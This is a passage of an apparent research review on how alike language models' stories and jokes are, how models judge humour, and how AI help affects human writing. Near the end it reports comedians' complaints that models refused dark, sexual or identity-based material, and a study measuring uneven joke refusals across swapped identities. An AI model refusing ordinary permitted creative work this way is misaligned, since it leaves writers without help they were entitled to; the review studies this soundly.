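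These similarities look very high beside the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

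| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' pairs from the same model | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, as a language model sorted them | 54% | 20% |
| Pairs in different groups, as a clustering program sorted them | 61% | 32% |

The top row uses a sampling method meant to increase variety, and ordinary sampling produced answers at least as similar. Pairs of answers from one model score above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Style may explain some of that gap, because the top row compares each model with itself while the other rows mix models.

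Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. In a plot of the answers, they saw two main clusters, one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compares time to, and found no real second cluster. In the answers from the original 43 models, 90.2% mention a river and 3.3% mention something to do with weaving. The models therefore look more alike on this request than the two clusters suggested.

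Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on newer models, so it exaggerates the general pattern. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus. Nobody has a matching set of human answers to show whether the models' 90% amplifies people's use of the metaphor or just reflects it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but they suspected that language models had written most of the crowd workers' answers.

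Jiang and colleagues also compared models with each other more directly. They pooled 1,250 answers to a request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would come from about 22 on average if the models were interchangeable. Models from different companies apparently have a good deal in common but also have habits of their own, which fits the high self-similarity in the Reddit stories.

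### Whether models are becoming more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* once and listed original uses for ten objects. Patel and colleagues grouped the models into nine release periods and measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between models from different developers within each period. From the first period to the last, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the lists of uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the open-ended requests.

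Some developers release many more models than others. To keep the most prolific developers from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, picking one model per family at random in each period. The trend was downward every time, so it doesn't depend on which models represent each family.

The increase in similarity could still depend on the measurement. Patel and colleagues turned each whole list of uses into a single embedding. If newer models write longer lists, or all arrange them under similar headings, the lists would look more alike even if the ideas were as varied as before. They name response length among the things that still need checking. They also suggest that models are becoming less creative, but that doesn't follow from the distances between embeddings, because each new model could be more creative than the last even if the models' ideas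 were becoming more alike.

### Why different companies' models agree

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI models' legal judgements with people's, lists several likely reasons why models resemble one another. Companies train them on overlapping web text, much of it from Common Crawl, and on the same task of predicting the next word. The companies' post-training methods also overlap. Patel and colleagues add distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

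Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace convergence to pre-training. They found that prompting alone could make base models give the same kind of repetitive answers as trained assistants. In their experiments, fine-tuning on sample answers could reveal or amplify convergence but not introduce it. If this holds generally, companies that train on similar web text would end up with similar models almost regardless of what they did afterwards.

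But recent base models, such as Olmo 3's, have already learned from some chatbot text, so the sameness of their writing could come from shared human writing or from the writing of earlier models. The goblin example also shows that a faulty reward can create at least some habits late in training.

Shared web text also can't easily explain an increase in similarity since 2023, because companies were already using Common Crawl that year. If the trend Patel and colleagues found is real, something else must have grown, such as the amount of AI writing on the web or the use of other models' answers in training. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, describe a feedback loop in which people pick up models' phrasing and their writing then becomes training text for new models.

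Names such as Elara point to distillation, but the evidence from ordinary phrases is weaker. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases, but similar wording is common in web advertisements. They also found that OpenAI's and Alibaba's models tended to be unusually similar to other companies' models. This could be because many developers trained on those models' answers, or because the two companies' models happened to be close to the average.

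The Reddit stories suggest that shared training data may not be enough to make models write alike. When the reference story was by one of the seven larger models, a story by a small version of Olmo 3 won only 26.6 to 47.4% of its comparisons. One of those seven, Olmo 3.1 32B, comes from the same developer and presumably learned from much of the same data. A model may also need a certain level of skill to write the story that other capable models would write.

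No study has separated these causes. Shared human text is enough to explain why models say that time is a river, and copying between models probably explains the name Elara. Shared text, copying and similar post-training are all still plausible explanations for the broader similarity in plots.

### Whether post-training makes writing less novel

Among the models in Thennal D K and Hatzel's study, the Olmo 3 version with only supervised fine-tuning had the lowest self-similarity, at 62.6%. The versions after preference training and reinforcement learning were more self-similar. This fits the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured in the general chat version of Olmo 3. The effect of post-training on novelty is less clear, and the studies that Thennal D K and Hatzel review on this seem to contradict each other.

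In *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2025), Lu, Sclar and colleagues measured how much of a text a program could piece together from word sequences on the web. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher for novelty than language models, and training models to be assistants lowered the models' scores considerably. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), Padmakumar, Yueh-Han and colleagues also counted unseen word sequences, but found that post-training raised novelty above the average human level. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* found that post-training also increased diversity in meaning.

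The studies disagree partly because the two more favourable ones also take quality into account. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories with 90 different plots, but only 10 of the stories are readable. After post-training, it writes 100 readable stories with 20 different plots. The total number of plots has fallen from 90 to 20, but the number among readable stories has risen from at most 10 to 20, so whether post-training has increased variety depends on whether the unreadable stories count.

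Novelty is how much a text differs from what people have already written, while variety is how much a model's texts differ from each other. The name Elara hardly appears in published novels, so using it in a story is novel. Using it in a thousandth story is just as novel by that measure, but adds nothing to the variety of the model's output. Post-training could therefore make a model's writing more novel and less varied at the same time.

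Thennal D K and Hatzel cite two further studies which found that novelty measured by counting word sequences doesn't match experts' judgements of creativity. A random string of words would be highly novel by this measure, and a moving story could consist entirely of common phrases.

### People who write with a model

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an early experiment on writing with a model's help, which they describe in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked participants to write short stories online, some on their own and some with access to story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with access to these ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were also more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser compare this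 to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off with the model's ideas, but if everyone uses them, readers get a narrower range of stories.

The model's instructions may partly explain the loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with 300 plots that a model wrote in ten personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone. The loss may therefore come largely from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions, which is how most people use chatbots.

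An earlier experiment suggests that post-training can make essays more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had the same people write alone, with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than solo essays on eight of ten topics, and their key points were more alike on six. GPT-3, a base model, had no significant effect overall. The two models share most of their training, so the difference probably comes from the feedback stage, though writers may also accept more suggestions from a model that gives better ones.

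Later research has found smaller effects on average than the early studies did. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimated from only six results in four studies that AI assistance reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small effect. A conference version of the same meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reported an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, this means a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a random piece of unassisted work about 59% of the time. The figure would be about 73% under the 2025 estimate and 50% if AI had no effect.

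The effect was strongest in tasks that ask for ideas within limits, such as ways to improve public transport. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences between writing, visual art and more open-ended thinking tasks. In a few of the studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat that result as preliminary, but if it holds up, a model's taste could affect what people write without the model.

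### Rewriting and trends over time

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a chatbot only to polish it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects style. The project, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, covered more than 880,000 texts and included both rewriting experiments and an analysis of trends over time. Its main figure, a 21 to 50% fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from the rewriting experiments.

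In these experiments, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished texts following neutral instructions, such as to rephrase them or make them clearer. The texts included 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning barely changed, with 87% of rewrites scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original, but the complexity of the writing varied less from one text to the next. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, fell by about 11 to 29%. The headline figure is larger because it measures the fall in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

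The rewriting experiments are good evidence of cause and effect because they compare the same texts before and after. But the effect may be smaller in practice, because the models rewrote everything, while a person might accept only a few suggestions. The models are also old, and newer ones might preserve more or less of an author's style. Rewriting also removed some clues about the authors. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), computer models were on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' characteristics from the rewritten texts.

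In their analysis of trends, Sourati and colleagues examined whether published writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They calculated how much the texts varied in complexity each month, and used a detection program to estimate how many of them AI had written. They then tested whether AI use in earlier months helped predict later changes in this variance.

| Type of writing | Texts | Variance after ChatGPT's release | Did earlier AI use predict it? |
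|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | Began a gradual decline | Yes, using the previous 20 months |
| Local news from Patch | 379,583 | Dropped at once, then declined slowly | No |
| Computer science abstracts | 80,238 | Continued an earlier decline almost three times as fast | Yes, using the previous 5 months |

All three kinds of writing became more uniform, but the evidence that AI caused this is uneven. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT existed. The sudden drop at Patch came too early for many reporters to have changed how they worked, so it may have another cause. The Reddit prediction looks statistically strong, but the test fits about 40 coefficients to 63 months of data, which makes a good fit less impressive. The rewriting experiments make it plausible that AI contributed to these declines, but they don't show how much.

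*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The wording became more varied, while the ideas became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues found the same combination in stories by the reasoning version of Olmo 3. More varied wording can be consistent with the finding about style, because variety of wording is different from variation in complexity. If every applicant starts to use an equally rich vocabulary, the words become more varied and the applicants become harder to tell apart.

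## What models judge to be funny

Models from different companies write similar stories and also tend to agree about which jokes are funny. Humour is a good test of taste because a joke depends on what its audience already knows and which rules they like to see broken. *Chumor 2.0* (He, He et al., 2024) gives the example of a Chinese joke in which Xiaoming gets hair extensions in the first lunar month and brings an uncle back to life. The joke works only for people who know the superstition that a haircut in that month kills your uncle, and some of them won't enjoy a joke about a dead relative.

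### A party game with ten cards

In *Cards Against Humanity*, players fill the blank in a question card with an answer card, often a rude one. On the game's website, a player sees one question and ten answers and picks the funniest. For *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) sampled 4,947 of these rounds and gave the same cards to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time. The researchers told the models in the prompt that profanity and political incorrectness were fine.

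The models chose the same card as the player 13 to 18% of the time, and Claude did so most often. Picking at random would match the player 10% of the time, and always picking the most popular card, without reading the question, would match 19.1% of the time. That rule had an advantage over the models because Fettach and colleagues calculated each card's popularity from 84,110 other rounds. A more elaborate program that learned from the same rounds and also used the question matched only 19.8% of the time.

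Pairs of different models chose the same card in 21 to 45% of rounds. When each of the five models judged the same round twice, its two choices matched between 49.5% of the time (GPT-5.2) and 63.3% of the time (Grok). Chance would give 10%, so each model's preferences are fairly stable.

All five models also favoured certain positions in the list. DeepSeek, for example, favoured the third card and Grok the last. Fettach and colleagues think this partly explains why the models agree with one another. But their measure of agreement compares runs in which the cards were in different orders, so two models that both favoured the third card would usually have picked different jokes. Position bias should therefore have made the models look less alike than they are.

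The models' picks also differed from the players' in subject. A card can have several topics, and another model, Mixtral 8x7B, assigned them.

| Topic of the chosen card | Players | GPT-5.2 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily or gross-out humour | 21% | 24% | 31–40% |
| Sex | 24% | 15% | 29–38% |
| Politics and society | 14% | 6–8% | 6–8% |
| Identity, such as race, gender or age | 10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

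Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may steer models away from transgressive jokes. The figures fit a narrower version of this idea, because four of the models avoided jokes about politics and groups of people but chose jokes about sex and bodily functions more often than players did. Without results from base models, though, the figures can't show whether post-training caused this.

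A program given only the topics and positions of the ten cards, and not the question, predicted Grok's choice in 36% of rounds, DeepSeek's in 35% and Gemini's in 34%. It did worse for Claude (24%) and GPT-5.2 (17%). Some of the models' picks therefore depend more on a preference for certain cards than on which card completes the joke. The success of the popularity rule suggests that players choose this way too.

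### How often two people would agree

An agreement rate of 13 to 18% can't be judged high or low without knowing how often two players would agree, and the logs can't show this because they contain only one player's choice for each round. Suppose that in every round 20% of players would pick one card and the rest would split equally among the other nine. Two random players would then agree 11% of the time, less often than any of the five models agrees with players. If 60% would pick the favourite, two players would agree 38% of the time, more than twice as often as any of the models does. The trained program's 19.8% implies only that at least about a fifth of players, on average, would pick the favourite, which is compatible with both cases.

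The missing figure also makes it harder to interpret the models' agreement with one another. If all five models always picked the favourite in the 20% example, they would agree with each other every time but with a player only a fifth of the time. Models can therefore agree with each other much more than with people just because their choices vary less. This can't fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 chose fewer cards about sex than the players did and the other four models chose more, so they can't all be exaggerating the players' preferences.

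Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, measured how closely people agreed on 90 pairs of jokes that models had written about news headlines. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.42 among three human raters and between 0.43 and 0.46 when they paired a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, with each rater. Llama agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This may be a favourable case, because they had already rejected several unreliable judges and gave the rest a checklist based on a theory of humour.

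In *HumorGen* (2026), three people agreed on only 31.7% of 60 pairs of jokes, so low scores on other humour tests should also be read with some caution. In *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025), Romanowski, Valois and Fukui had ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek pick out the funny lines in transcripts of stand-up comedy. None scored above 51% with any prompt, but agreement among the human evaluators also varied.

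### Whether models match some players better than others

A model could have a low average and still share one group's sense of humour. Fettach and colleagues checked for this in 824 players whose rounds they could identify, using survey answers about gender, sexual orientation, race, politics and country. They found no clear differences between groups.

The 824 players supplied 2,437 rounds, or about three each. Even if the players split into two equal groups, a gap of less than about three percentage points in how well the models match them could easily go unnoticed. For a group of 100 players, the margin of error would be roughly four points either way. These margins are large compared with the three to eight points by which the models beat chance. The result makes it unlikely that the models match one large group very well and the rest hardly at all, but it can't rule out moderate differences.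 The players were also mostly Western and had chosen to play a deliberately offensive game, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else.

Larger studies can find differences between groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected conversations with 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK, and reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that age was the main source of disagreement about which models were best. The study wasn't about humour, but it had far more people in each group.

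### Japanese one-liners

In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, players respond to a topic with a funny line. One topic asks for something to say while tearing up a coupon. A popular answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say things like "See you next time!" GPT-4.1's answer was "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?"

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took 200 topics from two Oogiri websites, half of them text and half pictures. They collected eight answers to each, including three by people, three jokes by models, a serious answer by GPT-4.1 and a popular answer to a different topic. Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities, and the three models rated the answers on the same scales. These are the average scores for funniness:

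| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a person, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| By a person, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| By a person, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Joke by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Joke by GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Joke by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
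| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Popular answer to another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Human raters preferred the human answers that had won more votes, and placed the models' jokes between the average and the least popular human answers. The models barely distinguished popular human answers from unpopular ones, and rated models' jokes about as highly as the best human answers, or higher. Overall, the correlation between a model's funniness scores and people's was only 0.17 to 0.27.

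Sakabe and colleagues think the models are lenient because developers train them to be agreeable. But the models gave low scores to the serious answers, so they weren't lenient about everything. They could apparently recognise a joke but not judge how good it was.

Sakabe and colleagues' main finding is that funniness was most closely linked to novelty for the models, but for people it was most closely linked to what the study terms empathy, meaning how easy an answer is to relate to. They conclude that people and models may have inherently different senses of humour.

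Some of this difference may come from the choice of answers. Models rated the serious answers much lower than the rest on both novelty and funniness, while the other kinds of answer had similar averages. A few serious answers could therefore create much of the link between novelty and funniness. In people's ratings, relatability also fell steadily from the most popular human answers to the least popular, so the link between relatability and funniness doesn't depend on the serious answers. Recalculating the correlations without the serious answers would show whether the models' preference for novelty remains.

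### Whether models notice that a joke is off topic

People and models disagreed most about answers written for other topics. People rated these the least funny of all, while Gemini rated them almost as funny as the most popular answers to the actual topic. This could be a matter of taste, since some people enjoy a reply that has nothing to do with the question. But the models might have failed to detect that the answers were off topic.

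The relevance ratings suggest that the models often failed to notice when an answer was off-topic. People gave the off-topic answers an average of 0.94 out of 4 for relevance, where 2 means "somewhat relevant". GPT-4.1 gave them 2.62, Claude 2.46 and Gemini 3.20.

Mistakes about relevance are only part of the explanation. People rated the off-topic answers 2.1 points less relevant than the most popular on-topic ones, and 1.9 points less funny. GPT-4.1 rated them 1.1 points less relevant but only 0.2 points less funny, so even when it rated answers as less relevant, this affected its funniness ratings less than it affected people's. Claude's ratings were closer to people's, with differences of 1.3 points for relevance and 0.6 for funniness.

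In *Oogiri-Master*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) paired a popular answer to one topic with a popular answer to a different topic, and asked crowd workers and models which was funnier as a response to the first topic. Across 100 such pairs, the majority of 21 crowd workers chose the on-topic answer 95% of the time. GPT-5 chose it 89.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4 83% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 62%.

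Gemini 2.5 Pro judged relevance badly in both studies, so its high scores for off-topic jokes probably reflect a mistake more than a taste. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 did better, but GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 is larger than Claude Sonnet 4, so their results may not apply to the models that Sakabe and colleagues tested. Their results do show that a language model can avoid this problem, at least when it compares two answers instead of scoring each one separately.

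Murakami and colleagues also paired popular and unpopular answers to the same topic. Claude Opus 4 agreed with the website's voters on 70% of these pairs, GPT-5 on 65.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61.7% and the crowd workers on 59%. With 100 pairs, these differences could be due to chance, but the models clearly didn't do much worse than the crowd workers. Murakami and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers differed from the website's regular users in age or interests. The raters in Sakabe and colleagues' study did agree with the voters, but its topics had especially popular top answers. If other people disagree with a group of voters as much as a model does, the model's disagreement isn't evidence of a nonhuman sense of humour.

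### Which voters the models resemble

Fettach and colleagues ask whether models might match groups of people who share a style of humour, even if the models don't match any demographic group. *Who Laughs with Whom?* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *Oogiri-Master*, had already looked for such groups by dividing 276 active users of an Oogiri website into seven clusters based on the answers they had voted for. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose the funniest answer to each of 897 topics, which had about 16 answers each on average.

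The researchers estimated how strongly each voter cluster and each model favoured features such as length, dialogue and wordplay. They then compared these estimates:

| Model | Correlation with all users | Correlation with the cluster fond of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.22 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.26 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.36 | 0.39 |

Users in that cluster liked dialogue and answers with several sentences, and disliked self-deprecating jokes and surreal nonsense. Their preferences correlated at −0.39 with those of another cluster, so people on one website can differ from each other at least as much as the models differ from the average user. The models and the users as a whole both disliked surreal nonsense, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models value novelty above all.

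Length may explain most of the resemblance. Several of the features measure length, such as the number of characters, words and sentences, so a shared preference for long answers counts several times in the correlation. The models in this study favoured very long answers, while *Oogiri-Master* found that popular answers tended to be a little shorter than unpopular ones.

The clusters also overlap heavily. Their silhouette score was 0.025, where a score near 1 means clearly separate groups and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. Nobody knows the users' ages or backgrounds, so the result can't show that the models have, say, a middle-aged sense of humour. The result also concerns features of jokes rather than individual jokes, and two people who both like long dialogues may still choose different ones.

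A model can also understand a joke without sharing its audience's taste. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell one of the ten best captions in a *New Yorker* cartoon contest, where readers vote on thousands of captions, from one ranked around 1,000th. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of the explanations OpenAI's o1-preview wrote for captions captured the joke. Yet giving these explanations to GPT-4o raised its accuracy only from 73% to 76%. Describing the magazine's audience in the prompt helped little, while training GPT-4o on readers' votes raised its accuracy to 84.7%, about the level of human experts.

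GPT-4o therefore mainly lacked knowledge of what these readers like. Other people may lack it too, since a reader of another magazine might understand every caption and still rank them differently.

### Jokes in Chinese and Japanese

A model can't judge a joke well if it misses the reference, and much of the training text for well-known models is in English. Ruiqi He and colleagues tested ten models on jokes from Ruo Zhi Ba, a Chinese forum known for wordplay and absurd logic. They had GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4 Turbo explain the jokes, then asked each of the ten models whether an explanation fully accounted for the joke. The two best models were right 60.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for three native speakers who judged 200 of the explanations.

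Even these figures overstate how well the models did. About 56% of the explanations were inadequate, so a model that rejected every explanation would have been right nearly as often as the best models were. GPT-4o accepted 80% of the inadequate ones. The test measured whether models understood the jokes, not whether they found them funny, so GPT-4o's mistakes don't necessarily mean it had a different taste in Chinese jokes. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

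ERNIE 4 Turbo, from a Chinese company, tied for first place with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its lack of a clear lead suggests that Chinese training text alone isn't enough to understand Chinese humour. In *CFunModel*, Yu, Hu and Wan (2025) trained a model specifically on Chinese humour, with more than 160,000 examples, including over 20,000 jokes from an online joke forum. It outperformed popular models at tasks such as recognising humour and choosing the next line in crosstalk, a traditional form of comic dialogue. Some of that improvement may have come from practice at the tasks themselves, so it isn't clear how much came from training on the jokes.

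*Oogiri-Master* comes closer to testing the effect of training text alone. It compares a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with a version that had further pre-training on Japanese text. The original averaged 41.3% accuracy on five humour tasks, and the version with extra Japanese averaged 44.6%. Murakami and colleagues take this as evidence that such training helps with Japanese humour, but guessing would have averaged about 41.7%. With only 600 questions in all, the 3.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The same comparison with a stronger model would be more informative, because such a model could already predict, to some extent, which answers Japanese voters find funny before the extra training.

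## What jokes models write and refuse

People who ask a chatbot for a joke often get one they have heard before. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT between January and March 2023, using ten wordings of the request and starting a new conversation for each joke. Of these, 917 were versions of the same 25 jokes. Four jokes made up about half of the total: a scarecrow wins an award for being outstanding in his field, a tomato turns red because it saw the salad dressing, a maths book is sad because it has too many problems, and scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything.

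All 25 jokes were already online in the same words. Their counts were too uneven to fit Jentzsch and Kersting's suspicion that ChatGPT was picking from a fixed list. Random picks from a list of 25 would produce each joke about 40 times, but the scarecrow joke appeared 140 times and 13 others fewer than 20 times each. Some of the rarer jokes mixed up two familiar ones. Twice, ChatGPT wrote that a man put his money in the blender to make time fly, which combines a joke about putting money in the freezer to get cold hard cash with one about putting a watch in the blender.

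### Whether newer models repeat themselves less

Models newer than the original ChatGPT still tell the atoms joke. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers that a conventionally fine-tuned model gave to "Tell me a funny joke." Three were the atoms joke, and four more were about a chicken that goes to a séance to get to the other side. *Persona Generators* (2026) reports that with standard prompting, jokes clustered around atoms, skeletons, a snail at a car dealership and a character called "Old man Hemlock", whose name seems to recur in jokes as Elias Thorne does in stories. Neither paper repeated the 2023 test, so their results can't show whether the share of repeated jokes has fallen from 90%.

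The ten answers came from a model trained on sample answers, so jokes can become repetitive without any preference training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research by Liu that attributes the repetition to preference training instead. After that training, 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test got answers that all meant the same thing. But those questions are factual, and a model that always gives the same correct answer is doing well, so the result is a poor guide to jokes.

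Models can probably write a wider range of jokes than they usually do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models and found that the models could write novel poems but usually didn't. For especially unusual prompts, the variety approached that of human poems. But an unusual request may not be enough to get a good joke. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked for a joke about cats, ChatGPT replied that a cat had put his paw in the air to catch a snowflake. The altered training method in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* produced more varied answers, but one of them, similarly, just warns against leaving clothes under trees because of the squirrels.

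Jentzsch and Kersting also found that ChatGPT explained real jokes accurately but invented explanations for failed ones. Two years later, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tested newer models on 600 jokes, from simple puns to topical humour, and found that none could consistently explain every type of joke.

### Model jokes against human ones

Some studies have found models' jokes funnier than people's. Axios' *AI asks* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of participants in a University of Southern California study rated ChatGPT's jokes funnier than human ones, while about 25% preferred the human jokes. Axios also reports that GPT-4o beat people at written humour but not at humour based on images.

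How models' jokes compare with people's depends a lot on which models and which people are compared. In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, raters in Sakabe and colleagues' study put models' jokes below the average answers on comedy websites. ChatGPT was also weak at humour even for its time. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compared humour in stories by 12 models, and ChatGPT scored 3.3 points to the best model's 6.5.

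In *AI Humor Generation*, Kim and Chilton (2025) compared models with human writers whose jokes were already popular. Their system, HumorSkills, writes captions for pictures. GPT-4o describes the picture and links it to situations from young people's lives, such as student loans or a disastrous group project. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 then writes 30 captions, and another model picks the best five. Thirty-two raters, who didn't know that AI had written any of the captions, scored these from 1 to 5, along with five by plain GPT-4o and the five most popular Instagram comments on the same picture.

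| Source of captions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most popular Instagram comments | 2.35 |
| HumorSkills | 2.27 |
| Plain GPT-4o | 2.06 |

Kim and Chilton conclude that HumorSkills was as funny as the Instagram comments, because the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The best estimate is still that the Instagram comments were very slightly funnier. On this scale 3 meant "somewhat funny", so the raters didn't find any source's captions very funny. Some of HumorSkills' lead over plain GPT-4o may come from discarding 25 of its 30 captions.

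Professional joke writers also like some AI jokes. In *JEST* (Toplyn and Amir, 2026), seven people who had written jokes for American television rated 80 short texts from 0 to 3 without knowing where they came from. The jokes came from Witscript, a program in which a language model follows a human expert's joke-writing methods, and ChatGPT wrote deliberately unfunny texts for contrast. Three of the more generous writers gave the top score to a joke that couples who laugh together stay together, unless they are laughing because one of them fell off the roof. Toplyn and Amir selected the texts to range from unfunny to very funny and included no human jokes, so the ratings don't show how good AI jokes usually are. The writers' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 1.74, which suggests even professionals would disagree about how good they are.

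### Comedians at the Edinburgh Fringe

The comedians in another study were much less impressed. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran workshops for 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Half took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and the rest online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience.

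They found the models useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a sketch, but usually had to supply the funny parts themselves. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". On a standard index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent, the models averaged 54.6.

Several comedians blamed the models' lack of a point of view. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up, suggests one way around this. Its participants enjoyed jokes in which the AI commented on human life from a machine's point of view, although they got tired of it complaining about being exploited.

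The comedians in Mirowski and colleagues' study also objected that they had trouble getting the models to write sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One said that a model stopped helping with dark material because it seemed to treat the comedian as suicidal. Another had written a monologue about Asian women and got a reply about fostering a "respectful and inclusive environment". A third pointed out that the model had readily written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. Many felt that moderation meant to protect minorities was suppressing minority comedians' own perspectives.

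These are 20 people's opinions of models from 2023. Mirowski and colleagues had predicted complaints about blandness and censorship and asked about both, which may have encouraged participants to complain. But comedians who avoid AI altogether would probably have been harsher.

### Swapping the teller and the target

The two monologues differed in more than race and gender, since one was about an Asian woman and the other was from the perspective of a white man. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) kept the request the same and swapped the identities. Kim, Son and colleagues wrote 80 request templates, such as "Write a joke from a [speaker] that attacks a [target] for being lazy." Half were openly hostile like this one, and half asked for something lighthearted. They filled the templates with 121 pairs of identities and sent the resulting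 requests to five models from 2024 and 2025.

GPT-4o then checked whether each answer contained the requested joke, and agreed with a human annotator on 97% of a sample. A harmless joke that ignored the request counted as a refusal. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused a joke than the same joke with the roles reversed:

| Joke | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
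|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person about a physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
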